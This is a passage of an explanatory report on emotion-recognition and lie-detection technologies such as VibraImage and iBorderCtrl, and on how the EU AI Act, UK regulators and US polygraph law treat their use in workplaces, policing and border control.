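Outside China, confirmed security uses are hard to find. VibraImage, a Russian program, infers stress and aggression from tiny vibrations of the head. Its sellers have marketed it in Japan and have said that security teams used it at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, but most accounts of its use come from them. In 2021 police in Lucknow, India, announced cameras that would alert officers to distress on women's faces, but the announcement doesn't show that the cameras worked or that officers acted on the alerts.

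Many other systems that sound similar identify people or detect physical events rather than emotions. Context reported that Delhi's prisons have been introducing facial recognition, which the head of the city's largest jail said would also alert staff to fights and falls. Dubai airport matches passengers' faces to their travel documents, and British police scan crowds for people on watchlists.

The clearest British example of emotion recognition had a mainly commercial purpose. Documents released in 2024 showed that Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, had tested Amazon software on images from station cameras. The software could estimate passengers' emotions, and the documents mentioned customer satisfaction and advertising revenue as reasons to do this. A contractor said the emotion feature had been switched off during the trial.

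The US federal government still relies heavily on the polygraph. A 2010 law requires US Customs and Border Protection to polygraph applicants for its law enforcement jobs, but the agency does not polygraph the travellers its officers question.

### What the EU has banned

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on emotion recognition. It defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data, which can be physical, physiological or behavioural. The definition excludes software that works only from written text and software that detects pain or fatigue, such as a system that warns a pilot who is getting drowsy.

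Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety purposes. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On 4 February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets the Act's prohibitions. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

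According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the guidelines interpret "workplace" broadly, to include hiring, and the exception narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use the exception to detect theft or fraud by staff, or to monitor them for stress or burnout.

Customers have much less protection than employees. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* explains that a call centre may not track its employees' emotions by voice, but that the ban doesn't stop it from tracking its callers' emotions. A shop may likewise use emotion recognition to look for suspicious customers, provided it does not track its staff and has sufficient safeguards. By the same reasoning, the ban would stop an airport from reading the emotions of its checkpoint officers, but not those of the passengers they screen.

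Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers intentions as well as emotions. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system mentions both, but Article 5 mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that intentions seem to be left out. Stevens & Bolton, a British law firm, reads the Commission's guidelines as covering both, and the Dutch data protection authority also interprets the ban as covering both.

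If the program that estimated how far Taiwanese job applicants had lied were used in Europe, it would count as workplace software because it assesses people for jobs. A supplier could argue that the ban does not cover the program, because it infers only honesty and lying is not an emotion. That argument is harder to make under the guidelines, which treat attitudes as equivalent to emotions so that companies cannot avoid the ban by calling emotions attitudes.

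### Policing and borders under the AI Act

Emotion recognition that the EU AI Act does not ban is classed as "high-risk", so suppliers may sell it and users may use it if they meet a list of conditions. Two other entries on the Act's high-risk list cover "polygraphs or similar tools", one in law enforcement and the other in migration, asylum and border control.

The second phrase covers much more than machines with finger sensors. The European Commission gives the example of border guards who take a traveller aside for an interview while an AI system analyses the traveller's verbal and non-verbal behaviour. A system like iBorderCtrl, the EU-funded lie detector for travellers, would therefore almost certainly be high-risk if a border agency adopted it.

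High-risk status does not itself permit police to use these tools. They would still need a legal basis outside the Act, which a country could refuse to provide. The Act lists the tools only "in so far as their use is permitted" under other EU or national law (quoted in Statewatch's *Annex I*).

The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which they must declare, but it sets no minimum. A company could declare that its lie detector was right three-quarters of the time, roughly the result of iBorderCtrl's main laboratory test, without stating how many harmless travellers it would flag for each dangerous one. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most high-risk systems. A careful agency would calculate that ratio as part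 of the assessment, though the Act doesn't explicitly require it.

Most of these conditions do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national inspection arrangements were late. The regulation left the ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools unchanged.

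| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban in workplaces and educational institutions |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is being used on them, with an exception for lawful uses against crime |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk conditions for emotion recognition and for polygraph-like tools |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for public authorities' systems that were already in use or on the market before December 2027 |

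An agency that installed such a system in 2026 and didn't significantly change it would therefore have until August 2030 to comply. Until then, data protection and human rights law would apply, but not the rules written for this technology. People may also find it hard to discover that a system exists, because police and border agencies have to register high-risk systems only in a non-public part of the EU's database. In KOK's *Annex Detailed recommendations Joint Statement Regulate Police AI*, campaign groups have asked for the same transparency that applies to others.

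The Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security or defence. A program that flagged people for loitering or moving oddly, without inferring emotion or intention, might fall outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition. A ban on automated behavioural detection had strong support in the European Parliament's plenary, according to KOK, but the Act does not contain one.

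### Britain's warning

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act, so its main limits on emotion recognition come from data protection and human rights law. In 2022 its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned organisations about emotion analysis, saying that algorithms not developed well enough to detect emotional cues risked "systemic bias, inaccuracy and even discrimination", as quoted in Recruiter's *Warning on use of emotion analysis technology* (2022). Stephen Bonner, the deputy commissioner, said the ICO had yet to see any such technology that satisfied data protection requirements.

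The ICO's language was stronger than regulators usually use, but it didn't ban the technology. An organisation that believes its system is accurate, necessary and fair can still try to persuade the ICO of that. In its 2025 strategy on AI and biometrics, the regulator said it would set a high bar for the lawful use of AI that infers emotions or intentions from people's bodies or behaviour.

British police mostly use facial recognition to identify people. Urquhart and Miranda (2022) studied the views of 26 frontline officers on live facial recognition and treated emotional AI as an emerging technology. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework for police use of facial recognition, and proposed that the framework should also cover software that infers a person's emotions or behaviour.

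### American rules on lie detectors

Congress has passed no law on emotion recognition, but it restricted lie detectors at work long before the EU did. Under the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, most private employers may not require or ask job applicants or employees to take a lie detector test. The law covers voice stress analysers and any similar device used to judge whether someone is honest. It would probably cover a camera that scored applicants for honesty, but probably not one that scored them for enthusiasm, although both would rely on the same kind of inference from the face.

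The law exempts federal, state and local governments as employers, which is why the border agency can test its own applicants. It also makes exceptions for some security and drug companies, and for employers investigating a specific theft or similar loss. As in Europe, the law restricts private employers more than it restricts the state.

State privacy laws follow a similar pattern. Illinois requires private companies to get written consent before they collect a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry, and people can sue companies that don't. But the law exempts state and local government agencies, and it was written with identification in mind. It may cover an emotion recognition program that maps the face, but a sensor that records only sweating or heart rate would collect none of the identifiers the law lists.

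### Are bodily signals treated differently?

The AI Act treats physiological signals much like faces and voices. The Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems include a smartwatch that infers its wearer's feelings from heart rate, according to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*. The draft isn't binding, but Jones Day expects regulators to use the final version as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). A thermal camera that inferred fear from the skin around a traveller's eyes should be high-risk for the same reason.

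EU data protection law gives biometric data special protection only when the data can identify someone, and a recording of a person's pulse or tone of voice may reveal an emotion without revealing who they are. Callers and staff can still have some protection without that special status. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank for using AI to analyse emotion in customer calls, even though the authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data.

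The exceptions in American employment law for security companies and theft investigations allow the polygraph, which measures bodily responses, but not voice stress analysers. Congress made that choice in 1988, before most of the research on either device, but the later evidence supports it. A polygraph test about a specific incident does clearly better than chance, whereas the voice analysers in the Oklahoma jail did not.

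Probation officers in Britain can also require some serious sexual offenders released from prison to take regular polygraph tests. Prosecutors cannot use the results as evidence against the offenders in a criminal trial, which limits the harm that a false result can do. Probation officers can use the answers to decide how closely to supervise someone.

### Why ban it in offices and allow it at borders?

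Recital 44 of the EU's AI Act gives two main reasons for banning emotion recognition at work and in schools. The first is weak science, in particular limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. These are close to the criteria that Barrett and colleagues used to judge facial expressions. The second is the imbalance of power, since an employee who objects to being monitored could lose their job and a student cannot easily leave school.

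Both reasons apply at least as strongly at a border. A scowl is no better a sign of anger in an interview room than in an office. A border guard, who can detain a traveller or send an asylum seeker back, has more power than most employers. The European Commission describes people at borders as "often in a particularly vulnerable position" and dependent on the authorities' decisions. It cites this as a reason to regulate the tools strictly, whereas a similar point about employees helped to justify a ban.

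The difference came from political negotiation. The Parliament's position would have banned emotion recognition in law enforcement and border management as well, but national governments wanted to keep more options open. When the Council, which represents them, announced the final deal in December 2023, it referred to the need to preserve the police's ability to use AI in their vital work. That statement was about AI in general, and governments did not offer evidence that emotion recognition in particular catches criminals.

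There is still a reasonable case for treating security differently. An employer gains little from knowing that a worker is bored, while a border agency that stopped one bomber might save hundreds of lives, so tolerating more mistakes there seems worthwhile. Police are also subject to courts and procedures that most managers are not. The Tony Blair Institute's *Inferential Biometrics* argues more broadly against banning emotion recognition outright, because a ban would probably also block beneficial uses.

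Critics answer that a tool can save lives only if it works. The EU's own data protection bodies called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and wanted it prohibited except for a few purposes such as health and research. In 2021 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, recommended that governments prohibit such analysis of faces in policing, education and staff assessment, where it could lead to discrimination (Biometric Update, *Council of Europe warns against biometrics-based emotion recognition*). EPIC (2024), an American privacy group, wants a ban in every setting.

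The critics have the stronger argument about screening crowds. Attackers are so rare that nearly everyone flagged would be harmless. The size of the disaster that screening might prevent is a reason to spend more on security, but it doesn't make a flagged person more likely to be an attacker. The critics' case is weaker for interviews about a specific crime, where the police already have grounds for suspicion and perhaps a detail that only the culprit would know. A blanket ban would treat a Concealed Information Test on a murder suspect the same as a camera used to detect fear in a departure hall, although the evidence for the test is far better.

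The AI Act doesn't distinguish between those two uses either, since both would be high-risk. It also doesn't cover screening by officers who watch for suspicious behaviour, the method with the longest record at airports, because it regulates only AI systems. An agency that replaced its software with officers and a printed list of such behaviours, as in SPOT, would not have to meet any of the Act's conditions, even if the officers made more mistakes than the software had.
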